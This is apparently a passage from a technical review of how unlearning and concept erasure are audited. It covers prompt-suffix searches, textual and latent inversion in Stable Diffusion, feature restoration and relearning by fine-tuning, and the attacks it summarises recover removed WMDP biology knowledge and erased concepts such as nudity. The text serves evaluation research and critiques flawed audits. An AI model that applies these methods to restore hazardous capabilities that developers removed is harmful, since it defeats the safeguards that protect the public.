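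The answers could also have come from the original model. According to Feng and colleagues, the search also favored prefixes that kept the unlearned model's internal activations close to those of the original model, which can answer many of the questions. The search compared the two models only on its training questions, so probably little information got through this way. An auditor can still rule out this source by running the search without the original model.

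Feng and colleagues ran an experiment to show that injection can happen. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions, then used seven of those questions to tune a prefix on the copy. When they gave the prefix to the unmodified model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as the prefix transferring answers that the copy had learned.

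The prefix seems more likely to have made the small model better at multiple-choice questions in general. The gain is roughly 177 additional correct answers, and a search over seven questions doesn't reward storing the answers to the rest. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect in models trained on filtered data, and suspected that test-taking strategies caused it. The unmodified model, which had not undergone unlearning, may also have contained more biology knowledge than its answers without the prefix reflected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A test with a copy overfitted to shuffled answers would help. If the prefix from that copy pushed the unmodified model toward the shuffled answers, the prefix would have to encode them.

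A prefix can raise a score by 14 points in a model that has unlearned nothing. Compared with that, the RMU model's gain of 24 points looks substantial and the NPO model's gain of 16.5 points looks much less so, although the models differ in size and starting score.

Later results count against the idea that a long prefix can raise any model's score. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya used the same kind of search on five unlearning methods. With Llama-3-8B, four of the unlearned models reached 49% to 62% on the biology questions, but the RMU model only went from 25% to 28%. If injected answers or test-taking tricks were enough, they should have worked there too. But this model was so badly damaged that it may have been unable to use a trick. It scored 26% on harmless biology questions close to the forgotten topic, all of which the original model had answered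 correctly. On Zephyr, they tested the same public RMU model as Łucki and colleagues and reached 36%, compared with 54% in the earlier search.

Diamant and colleagues also put example questions with their correct answers in front of each test question. This made no difference for most of the models, but the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM improved from 27% to 40% when the examples came from the forgotten material. It reached 47% with harmless examples from neighboring topics and 56% with examples from school and college biology. The examples with the least information about the forgotten material helped the most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the examples were injecting the missing knowledge.

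### The same knowledge in different formats

Łucki and colleagues scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D and taking the most probable letter as its answer, even if the model would never have written any of them. Feng and colleagues compared this with other ways of scoring and found that, with the optimized prefix, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. They take this as a sign that the prefix may improve multiple-choice performance without giving access to the unlearned knowledge.

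The low score is hard to interpret too. RMU scrambles the model's activations once it detects a forbidden topic, and a prefix tuned on letters may let the model produce a single correct token but not a coherent sentence. Łucki and colleagues found that their best prefixes did not necessarily restore the model's ability to converse. Other prefixes did, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The 26.3% score is more relevant to what a user could get out of the model with this prefix, while the letter score is more relevant to whether some of the knowledge is still in the weights, where another method might reach it.

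Feng and colleagues found that the choice of format can even change which unlearning method looks better. They took 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects and searched for a short suffix that would make the model answer correctly, judging success in three ways:

- The correct letter is more likely than the other three letters. RMU and NPO reduced the success rate only slightly.
- The correct letter is more likely than every other token in the vocabulary. Both methods reduced the success rate a great deal.
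- The model writes out the correct answer. RMU reduced the success rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

The first of these tests comes close to answer-forcing. The search could freely choose five tokens, or about 75 bits, but selecting one of four letters takes only two bits, so it isn't surprising that unlearning made little difference.

### Charging for the length of the prompt

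This experiment adapts a measure from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, which allows the auditor to aim directly at the text in question but charges for every token of the prompt. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where y is the text, x* is the shortest prompt that makes model M output y exactly, and the bars mean length in tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt is shorter than the text, and the researchers then count the text as memorized. To look for x*, they start GCG with five random tokens. If it succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more.

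Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on text that their models could not have memorized: 100 random token sequences and sentences from news articles published after training. GCG could make the models output this text, but never with a prompt shorter than the text itself. By the same measure, Pythia-1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations. The researchers then applied the measure to a model that was unlearning TOFU authors by gradient ascent. After 16 steps the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, yet a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1. For Harry Potter text, the share was nearly the same before and after unlearning.

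Comparing the prompt's length with the output's works because a token in the prompt can carry about as much information as a token in the output. It would not work for soft prompts, because a single vector that produces 150 random characters would give a very high ratio even though nobody has written that text before.

A low ratio also doesn't show that the text is gone. GCG may miss the shortest prompt, so it can underestimate the ratio but not overestimate it. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend the measure as a strict test of memorization. If a text still counts as memorized after unlearning, the unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. In their own test of written answers, the median ratio on the biology questions was 1.25 for the RMU model and 2.50 for the original model. Their version of the ratio is a little less strict than the original measure because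 it counts only the suffix, not the question before it.

### Keeping the answer out

The most direct safeguard is to withhold the answers from the search. Under Hu and colleagues' definition of an audit, the auditor receives the unlearned model, the unlearning algorithm, the retain set and the questions from the forget set without their answers. The answers are used only at the end, for scoring. An auditor who already knows part of an answer could use that part as the search target, which Haokun Chen and colleagues suggest might be enough to bring out the rest. The auditor should then credit the model only with what the target left out.

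Answers can also leak through the model that writes the prompts. Diamant and colleagues tried PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts for another and revises them after each reply. The prompt-writing model sometimes stated the answer while introducing the question. The researchers could detect this by checking whether the reply merely repeated a fact from the prompt, but they could not reliably detect hints toward the right option, so they left PAIR out of their final evaluation.

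Held-out questions only help if knowing one answer doesn't help with another. TOFU is weaker on this point because Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions about some of its fictitious authors raised a model's score on questions about others. Hu and colleagues' invented postcodes are safer, since knowing one person's postcode doesn't help a model produce anyone else's. They are also harder to guess. A code of three letters and three digits carries about 24 bits, compared with two for a four-choice answer, so even a few exact recoveries are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

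Many shared patterns are hard to spot in advance, and for those the auditor needs a reference model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds one for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed, which is feasible because the models are small. It also keeps a sealed pool of test questions. The auditor should run the whole search again on the reference model, because a prefix tuned on the unlearned model may not suit another model.

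Feng and colleagues also propose that auditors state an injection budget, a limit on how much information the search may add. They admit that counting bits is a rough way to set it, but the count is still useful for typed prompts. A prefix of fewer than 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could not hold the 380 bits from the example above, so a score of 55% could not come from answers stored in the prefix alone. It could still come from a general test-taking strategy, which takes very few bits to encode.

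A budget of this kind hardly restricts soft prompts. Kuratov and colleagues calculate a vector's theoretical capacity by multiplying its length by the number of bits per entry, which gives 65,536 bits for Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision. Even the roughly 4,500 bits they could use in practice are more than it takes to encode all the WMDP biology answers.

Sometimes the auditor deliberately adds information to the prompt. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) puts two true question-and-answer pairs about a forgotten TOFU author before a third question about the same author. This imitates a realistic risk, a user who already knows something and wants the rest. But the first two answers may make the third easier to guess, and running the same prompts on TOFU's reference model would show by how much.

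Feng and colleagues ask for a table showing how much each model reveals under each question format. Practice has been slow to change. The scores in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, from August 2026, all come from multiple-choice questions. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still includes a test that optimizes a 20-token suffix toward the correct answer on 25 TOFU questions and treats a low success rate as a good result. But the suffix may have forced the correct answers it produced, and a low success rate may only mean that 200 optimization steps were too few to force more.

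## Inversion searches in image generators

Auditors of image generators also risk supplying the removed content themselves, because their searches usually start from pictures of it. A successful search may have found the concept in the model or copied it from those pictures. Researchers in this field call unlearning "concept erasure". The concept can be an artist's style, an object, a person or nudity. Most of these researchers test erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model.

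Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into text embeddings and draws random noise, an array of 16,384 numbers. A network called a U-Net then estimates how much of the array is noise. The embeddings influence this estimate through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. The sampler removes some of the noise and repeats the process, often for 50 steps. A decoder then turns the cleaned array into a picture. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), the same noise and text always produce the same picture.

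Erasure usually changes the U-Net's weights. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the U-Net to steer away from a concept when a prompt names it, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the weights unchanged and steers away from the concept during generation.

### Learning a new word for the concept

Textual inversion fits the embedding of a made-up word to sample pictures of the erased concept. The auditor encodes a sample picture as an array, adds noise to it, and has the frozen model predict that noise from a prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the new word. Gradient descent changes only the word's embedding, v, to reduce the error:

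v* = argmin over v of E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

- ε is the noise that the auditor added.
- z_t is the encoded picture with the amount of noise that belongs to step t.
- c(v) is the text embedding of the prompt with v in it.
- ε_θ is the noise that the frozen model predicts.
- E averages over sample pictures, noise and steps.

The auditor then uses the word in prompts with fresh random noise and checks whether the concept appears in the new pictures.

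Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested inversion searches on seven erasure methods, to their knowledge all that existed for Stable Diffusion at the time. They learned each new word from sample pictures, using 6 for a style, 30 for an object and 25 for a person. When a prompt named one of ten erased objects, a classifier recognized the object in 9.9% of the pictures on average. With the learned word, it recognized the object in 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. The corresponding figures for two film stars were 8.2%, 67.1% and 90.9%. Fifty people also rated how well pictures matched an artist's style on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 1.3 to 3.7 with the learned word.

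Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods probably work as input filters, which block the concept's usual names but leave the concept in the model. They also found that words learned on an erased model worked in the original. This is weaker support than it seems, because the erased model is an edited copy of the original, and a word that carried information from the sample pictures might well work in both.

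Pham and colleagues' statement that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" goes beyond their results. With Forget-Me-Not, the classifier still recognized three of the ten objects in at most 0.2% of pictures. The paper notes that models on which the search failed can also draw poorly in response to unrelated prompts, so some of these failures may reflect damage to the model. Ordinary textual inversion also failed on SLD and on negative prompting, a simpler form of steering, until Pham and colleagues changed the objective so that the learned word cancelled the steering. Neither SLD nor negative prompting alters the weights, so the concept was certainly still there, and these two successes are little evidence about erasure that does alter them.

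A learned word can also produce the concept more often than its real name does. With SLD, the classifier recognized a garbage truck in 94.8% of pictures made with the learned word, compared with 83.2% of those the original model made with the name. On a nudity benchmark, adding the learned word raised the average number of detections from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the original model. That comparison is uneven because the researchers put the learned word in front of every prompt, including the many that don't explicitly ask for nudity.

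Tools for personalizing a model can also restore what a developer erased, which Liu and Zhang (2025), who mainly study fine-tuning, describe as a possible paradox in *Erased or Dormant?*. People normally use textual inversion, one such tool, to add their own subjects to a model, so Pham and colleagues checked whether it could produce things that a model had never learned. It worked much worse for two film characters that were rare or absent in a large public image collection than for two that were common there. It also worked worse for the digit 0 on a small model they had trained on handwritten digits without zeros. These comparisons are the right kind, but they rest on a handful of example pictures, and worse results don't rule out some success without prior knowledge.

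The term "embedding inversion" sometimes covers searches like this one, but in research on language models it usually means reconstructing a text from the vectors a model computed from it. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Słowikowski and Majewski optimize one input embedding at a time until GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduces the text's final-layer vectors, then look for a real token near the result. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly. This is a privacy attack on somebody's input, and it shows that the vectors contain the text whether or not the model has learned anything about its subject.

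### Running a picture backward

Latent inversion leaves the words alone and searches for starting noise that regenerates a given picture. DDIM's steps can run in reverse:

z_t = a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

Here z_0 is the encoded picture, z_T is the starting noise, c is the text embedding, and a_t and b_t are constants from the sampler's schedule. The unknown z_t appears on both sides, so standard inversion substitutes a noise prediction made from z_{t−1}. This introduces a small error at every step. More careful methods search for a z_t that satisfies the equation, for example by minimizing

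L_t = ‖a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − z_t‖²

The auditor then generates a picture from z_T with the same erased model and compares it with the one they started from.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) tested nine erasure methods and six concepts by searching for inputs that would make the erased models rebuild pictures of the erased concepts. The search used an inversion method that refines each step several times, with each picture's caption as the text prompt. The erased models rebuilt the pictures about as accurately as the original model did. A detector found churches in 96% of the rebuilt church pictures, both for the models with that concept erased and for the original.

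A rebuilt picture is the image version of a forced answer, and is not enough to show that a model knows the concept. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the encoded picture, so it can hold the whole picture. If the steps are small enough, deterministic sampling is also reversible, so every picture has a matching starting point in any such model, including one that has learned nothing.

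Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore asked whether the model would be at all likely to start from the noise they found. They used its negative log-likelihood under the normal distribution from which the sampler draws:

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½ · ‖z‖²

Random noise made up of 16,384 numbers scores about 23,200. The distance between the scores for random noise and those for the erased concept's pictures was divided by the same distance for unrelated photographs. A ratio near 1 means the concept's pictures are about as likely as ordinary ones, and successful erasure should raise the ratio. For churches, the ratio was between 1.78 and 2.17 in the erased models and 2.06 in the original, so erasure had hardly changed it.

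However, the formula depends only on the length of z. A faint outline of a church, scaled to the typical length of 128, would get the same score as random noise. The similar ratios could mean that the erased models still contain information about what churches look like, or that the test can't detect whether they do. Rusanovsky and colleagues had no reference model to settle this. They also count a picture as remembered if the model can generate it by generalizing, which is a looser standard than an unlearning audit needs.

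One experiment showed that inversion has limits. When a picture of a church was cut into small squares, shuffled and inverted, the reconstruction was poor. The score of the recovered noise was about seven standard deviations from the typical value, compared with about two for the intact picture. But this result may not apply to a model trained without pictures of churches. The shuffled picture looked like no photograph, while such a model would still have learned walls, windows and sky from other pictures.

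The ratio can also obscure damage. In a model that had unlearned nudity with a method called EraseDiff, the noise for ordinary photographs was about 14 times as far from typical as in the original model. Yet the ratio was only 0.54, which by itself suggests that nudity was more likely than ordinary photographs.

Rusanovsky and colleagues then looked for several starting points for one picture. They encoded an unrelated photograph, adjusted the encoded array for 3,000 steps until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and inverted that array as before. Repeating this with ten unrelated photographs produced ten well-separated noise arrays. Their average cosine distance ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 across the six concepts, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. They infer that complete erasure may be intractable. However, the original model gave nearly the same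 distances, and the 3,000 steps used only the decoder, so much of this variety probably arises because the decoder turns many different arrays into nearly the same picture.

### Comparing the routes

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of inversion on ESD, UCE and Receler, a method whose training includes adversarial prompts. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, and counted how often a detector found the erased category again. When a prompt named the category, the original model produced it 96.1% of the time.

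| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the category | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimized text prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Word learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

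Adversarial training protected Receler against optimized text and partly against learned words, but not against inverted noise. This matters to companies that offer picture editing, because editing programs often invert users' uploaded pictures.

The table is less informative about what knowledge remains in the models. Weng and colleagues learned a separate word for each reference picture, so each word needed to describe only one example. They also had no reference model. In the last row, the noise comes from inverting a picture with the unerased model, so an outside model helped prepare the input. Early in generation, their own defense finds the part of the array associated with the erased category and overwrites it with fresh noise. This reduced ESD's rate from 92.9% to 35.1% without changing the weights, which suggests that the original noise carried much of the information about the picture.

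### An empty prompt and an untrained network

By 2026 some developers had trained their erasure methods to resist learned words, so a failed textual inversion might mean only that text could no longer reach the concept. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed text from the search. When they inverted a picture with a prompt that named the erased concept, the erased model counteracted the prompt and the reconstruction failed. With an empty prompt, standard inversion came closer but lost details such as the artist's style, because errors accumulated from step to step. They therefore minimized L_t at every step, with the empty prompt as c.

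An inversion search regenerated erased concepts from models treated with leading erasure methods, and Xiang and colleagues called such a reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. Five months later, in *TINA+* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues reported a serious problem with that argument. Unconstrained inversion could make even a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing, rebuild the target.

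They noticed that these false reconstructions follow paths that ordinary diffusion would not take. When a diffusion model's training procedure adds noise to an encoded picture z_0, the expected squared length of the array at step t is

ᾱ_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · k

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 toward 0 as noise replaces the picture. On the false paths, the squared length drops far below the expected level. TINA+ penalizes such drops. It also begins the search from a slightly noisy version of the picture, because the steps with almost no noise are unstable. Xiang and colleagues tested it on twelve erasure methods and four kinds of erasure task. They report that it suppressed the false reconstructions and still recovered erased concepts, including in cases where attacks through text had largely failed.

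This is a better test than TINA. It resembles the likelihood test of Rusanovsky and colleagues, but applied along the whole path instead of only at its end. However, an untrained network is an easy control because it has learned nothing about images. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can no longer draw churches needs to see the search fail on a model that can draw everything except churches.

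### The effort needed to bring a concept back

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Kevin Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between erasure methods that steer generation away from a concept and those that destroy the model's ability to produce it. Shi, Wei and colleagues report in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) that Lu's team tested for this difference by supplying visual context, disturbing the path from noise to picture, and guiding generation with a classifier. Classifier guidance can push a model toward almost anything if it is strong enough, so the result of that test depends on the strength used.

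Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, turns that strength into a measurement called the least-action barrier. Let A be the event that the concept appears in the picture and P(A) its probability under the erased model. An auditor may add a push u_t to the generation process at each moment. The smallest average effort that makes the concept appear every time is

B(A) = −log P(A) = min over u of E[½ ∫ ‖u_t‖² dt]

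The rarer an outcome is, the larger the push it needs. B is also the amount of information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the push adds to the model's own behavior. The method therefore accounts for how much the audit helps the model, much as the adversarial compression ratio accounts for the length of a prompt.

The exact minimum is out of reach for a model as large as Stable Diffusion, so Zhu optimizes one push per sampling step and adds a penalty if the concept does not appear. Two independent image-recognition models have to agree that it has, because the optimizer can fool a single one. Zhu then drew 1,500 ordinary samples from each erased model, using prompts that named the concept, and counted with other detectors how often it leaked through. For nudity, the estimates compare with the measured rates as follows (RECE is a stronger relative of UCE):

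| Method | Estimated barrier (nats) | Measured leak rate | −log of the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | near 0 | 85.5% | 0.2 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The estimated barriers rank the methods correctly, but their sizes are wrong. If they were accurate, the last column would be close to the barrier, allowing for the different detectors. With a true barrier of 224.5 nats, the concept would essentially never appear, but it appeared in about one sample in 70. Zhu therefore claims only that the rankings are reliable. Across 18 pairs of concept and method, the rank correlation between barrier and leak rate was −0.76. In all 18 comparisons between two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. Eleven of these comparisons included SLD, which barely erases anything and is easy to rank last, but the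 ranking was also correct in the other seven.

Broad damage does not seem to explain the high barriers, because the ESD and UCE models followed unrelated prompts about as well as the original model did. But a high barrier doesn't prove that the concept was removed. The search can miss a smaller push that also works, so its result is only an upper limit on the smallest one. When Zhu let the optimizer run 2.5 times as long, the estimates fell by about 40%. The search also keeps the prompt fixed, so the barrier is weak evidence about other prompts. Some models with high barriers still produced the concept under a text attack.

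### Restoring internal features

Shi and colleagues intervene inside the network instead of searching its inputs. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. Their audit has four steps:

1. Run the original and the erased model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene.
2. Select 30 features that responded strongly to the concept in the original model and respond less after erasure.
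3. Add the original model's response on those features to the erased model's activations while it generates pictures of new scenes.
4. Repeat this with the same values on randomly chosen features.

Shi and colleagues applied this to six erasure methods and thirteen concepts. Their results cover the 67 of 78 combinations that had enough cases in which erasure had worked under ordinary prompts. They counted a concept as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points. This happened in 22 combinations with one way of choosing the layers, 37 with the other, and 40 with at least one of the two. Those 40 included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

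These results are exploratory because some test results had influenced the design. When Shi and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and repeated it for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the exploratory runs for the same combination. With random features, it found none in 48. The difference was smaller on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image generator, where the detector found a cat in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 with random features. Some pictures that the detector counted as cats in the exploratory runs showed cat fur but no cat.

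Random features control for the effect of disturbing the network, but not for the information the audit adds. The added values come from a model that can generate the concept, and Shi and colleagues found that these values could make the concept appear even when the prompt didn't mention it. They acknowledge that the erased model may be building the concept from what the audit supplied.

Failed searches are also hard to interpret. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the selected features rarely restored the style, but adding the plain average difference between the original model's activations with and without the style brought back the brushwork.

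## Recovery by fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues added information to a model's activations while it was running, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In a relearning attack, an auditor briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and checks whether the removed capability returns. Anyone who downloads a model can do the same, so the result matters directly for models with public weights. Auditors also run relearning attacks on models that users will only reach through prompts, because fine-tuning may bring out capabilities that a prompt search misses.

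Che and colleagues argue, by analogy with safety engineering, that auditors should put a model under more stress than its users will, because auditors can't test every prompt. Engineers similarly design a building to carry several times the load they expect. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out a capability, an untested prompt is less likely to. Fine-tuning also needs far fewer passes through the model than a GCG search, since their longest runs took only 50 training steps.

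Fine-tuning can test whether a capability is gone only if it is strong enough to bring out knowledge still in the weights and does not teach the model the missing knowledge.

### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning attack that can't teach the answers it tests for. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. The information is gone if

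I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, in a world where the answer was 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

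1. Collect facts that the developer wanted to remove and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Divide them at random into a training group T and a test group V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.
5. Do the same with the original model.

Unlearning may have hidden all the facts in the same way, for example by making the model avoid the subject. Training on T should then reverse this and bring V back too. If the facts are gone, training on T can't restore V, because T contains nothing about it. The result is a recovery rate:

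Recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T)

The original model gets the same training because fine-tuning also teaches a model how to answer the test's questions, which can raise its score whether or not it has unlearned anything.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned were the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from subjects with little overlap, and a version of WMDP without questions that gave each other away. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. Recovery rates were all above 88% for unlearned models that had kept at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on the retain set. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%,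 fine-tuning brought back most of the forgotten years.

The recovery rate is a little too generous because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70%, a model that guesses its way to 25% still has a recovery rate of 36%. A better formula uses a reference model that has had the same fine-tuning:

Corrected rate = (A_U − A_R) / (A_O − A_R)

A_U, A_R and A_O are the accuracies of the unlearned, reference and original models on V. If the original model's accuracy is 70% and the reference model's is 25%, a recovery rate of 88% becomes a corrected rate of 81%, so the main finding still holds.

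Deeb and Roger did run this control for a fourth dataset, made of random names and birth years. A model that had never seen the dataset scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Luck may explain much of the excess over 25%, since they reported the best result from six learning rates and six passes over the data.

The birthdays also gave a different result from the other datasets, with a recovery rate that was high for RMU but below 35% for the two other methods. That is not far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all the answers, so those two methods may have removed the birthdays. The original model had learned them in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such changes are superficial and easy to reverse. TOFU models also learn their facts this way, so TOFU may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from a model's main training.

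A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not bring back V. Deeb and Roger tested a model in which they had deliberately hidden individual birthdays. Its accuracy still rose from 35% to 83%, but they don't know whether this carries over to more natural cases. The design also doesn't suit skills, because it would be hard to divide an ability such as writing code into two parts so that practicing one didn't help with the other.

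### What 65 models showed about prompts

Che and colleagues compared attacks on inputs with attacks on the model itself. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each run, and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 unlearned models. They ran eleven attacks on each.

Five attacks used prompts made of real text: GCG, a similar program called AutoPrompt, BEAST (which assembles a prompt from tokens the model considers likely), a version of PAIR, and a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two perturbed the embeddings or the activations of an internal layer, and one deleted 15% of the weights. The remaining three fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text or on biology papers. For the biology papers, they trained either all the weights or, using LoRA, only a small set of added ones.

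The table gives the scores on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each method:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
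| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting trains the model so that its internal states on the forgotten topic point in directions unrelated to the original ones. This method had the best balance between forgetting and general ability, scoring 0.96 on a scale where the original model gets 0 and perfect unlearning gets 1. Searching prompts raised the model's biology score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40, so an auditor who only searched prompts might have passed the model.

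Fine-tuning produced most of these large recoveries. Some may have needed more training than the stated limit of 16 steps and 128 examples, because the listed settings include runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. The shortest run was within that limit, with a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, and it raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught the models that much about hazardous biology.

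For each model, Che and colleagues compared the stronger of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat the input attack on 64 of the 65 models. They also tried a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Most of the team did not know the details of this attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

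Fine-tuning on biology is not the best way to predict which models are vulnerable to prompts. Across the 65 models, the input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, while their correlations with tampering attacks varied more and were generally weaker. Perturbing embeddings or activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the milder forms of tampering, followed the input attacks most closely. Only deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still correlated clearly with the private attack. Fine-tuning on the subject itself therefore suits an auditor who wants a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover, but milder tampering may be better for ranking models by their vulnerability to prompts.

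Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results improve a forecast of the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between forecast and outcome was modestly higher when the four could include tampering (0.83) than when all four were input attacks (0.77).

Che and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in the results of 11 attacks on 65 models. This method replaces each model's eleven results with a smaller number of combined scores, called components, that capture as much of the variation as possible. Three components explained 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The first component mostly separated the two kinds of biology fine-tuning from everything else.

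The 89% may overstate how much the attacks have in common. Che and colleagues describe centering the scores but not putting the attacks on a common scale, so the attacks whose scores varied most would have had the most influence. The models are also not independent, since 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. For the same reason, 64 successes out of 65 are much weaker evidence than 64 successes in separate experiments.

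### An upper bound or a regularity

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites Che and colleagues for the claim that fine-tuning attacks set an upper bound on what other attacks can achieve, because fine-tuning can change the weights directly. Che and colleagues make the weaker claim that fine-tuning gives conservative estimates in practice.

In principle, unlimited fine-tuning gives an upper bound on what any prompt can recover, because an auditor could train the model to behave as if a given prompt were always present. This bound is useless, though, because unlimited training can also teach a model every answer on the test. The bound is therefore 100% for every model, even one that never had the capability.

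The short runs that auditors use don't guarantee a bound. Each run follows one path through the possible weights, and a good prompt may do something that this path never reaches. In the experiments, the bound failed for one of the 65 models with the ordinary input attacks and for five with the private one. It also failed for the original Llama model, where the best input attack raised the score to 75% and the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%.

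The regularity that Che and colleagues found comes from one base model and one subject, and it may not hold even for other tests on that subject. When they gave the models a separate biology test from the UK institute, the tampering results added little to what the WMDP scores already predicted.

A failed fine-tuning run is therefore evidence that prompts will also fail, but not proof. If the auditor can rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the knowledge, a successful run shows that the knowledge was already in the weights, but not that any prompt can elicit it. Representation rerouting might still protect a model reasonably well when users can reach it only through a chat window, even though it offers no protection once the weights are public.

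### Fine-tuning that teaches

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on questions it has never seen, even if it had no relevant knowledge beforehand. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before the TOFU dataset existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. After they fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on the others.

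Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations that let a model generalize from one author to another. GPT-4 invented all the authors, so shared patterns would not be surprising. The fine-tuning may also have taught a small model how to answer multiple-choice questions. Because there are ten questions per author, an auditor who repeats the experiment should keep all the questions about one author in the same group. Otherwise, the training questions may contain facts about the authors in the test. Any of these effects could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model has hidden knowledge.

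For WMDP, there is good evidence that little of the recovery comes from the model learning the answers during fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues took the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU and fine-tuned it on five samples from the retain set. These were harmless texts on other subjects, so they couldn't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions. The model's biology score still rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, nearly the original model's level.

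### Fine-tuning that repairs

Another possibility is that fine-tuning repairs a model that unlearning has broken. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested for side effects on related knowledge. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set, in five passes, and measured accuracy on the forgotten biology, on harmless biology close to it, and on general knowledge:

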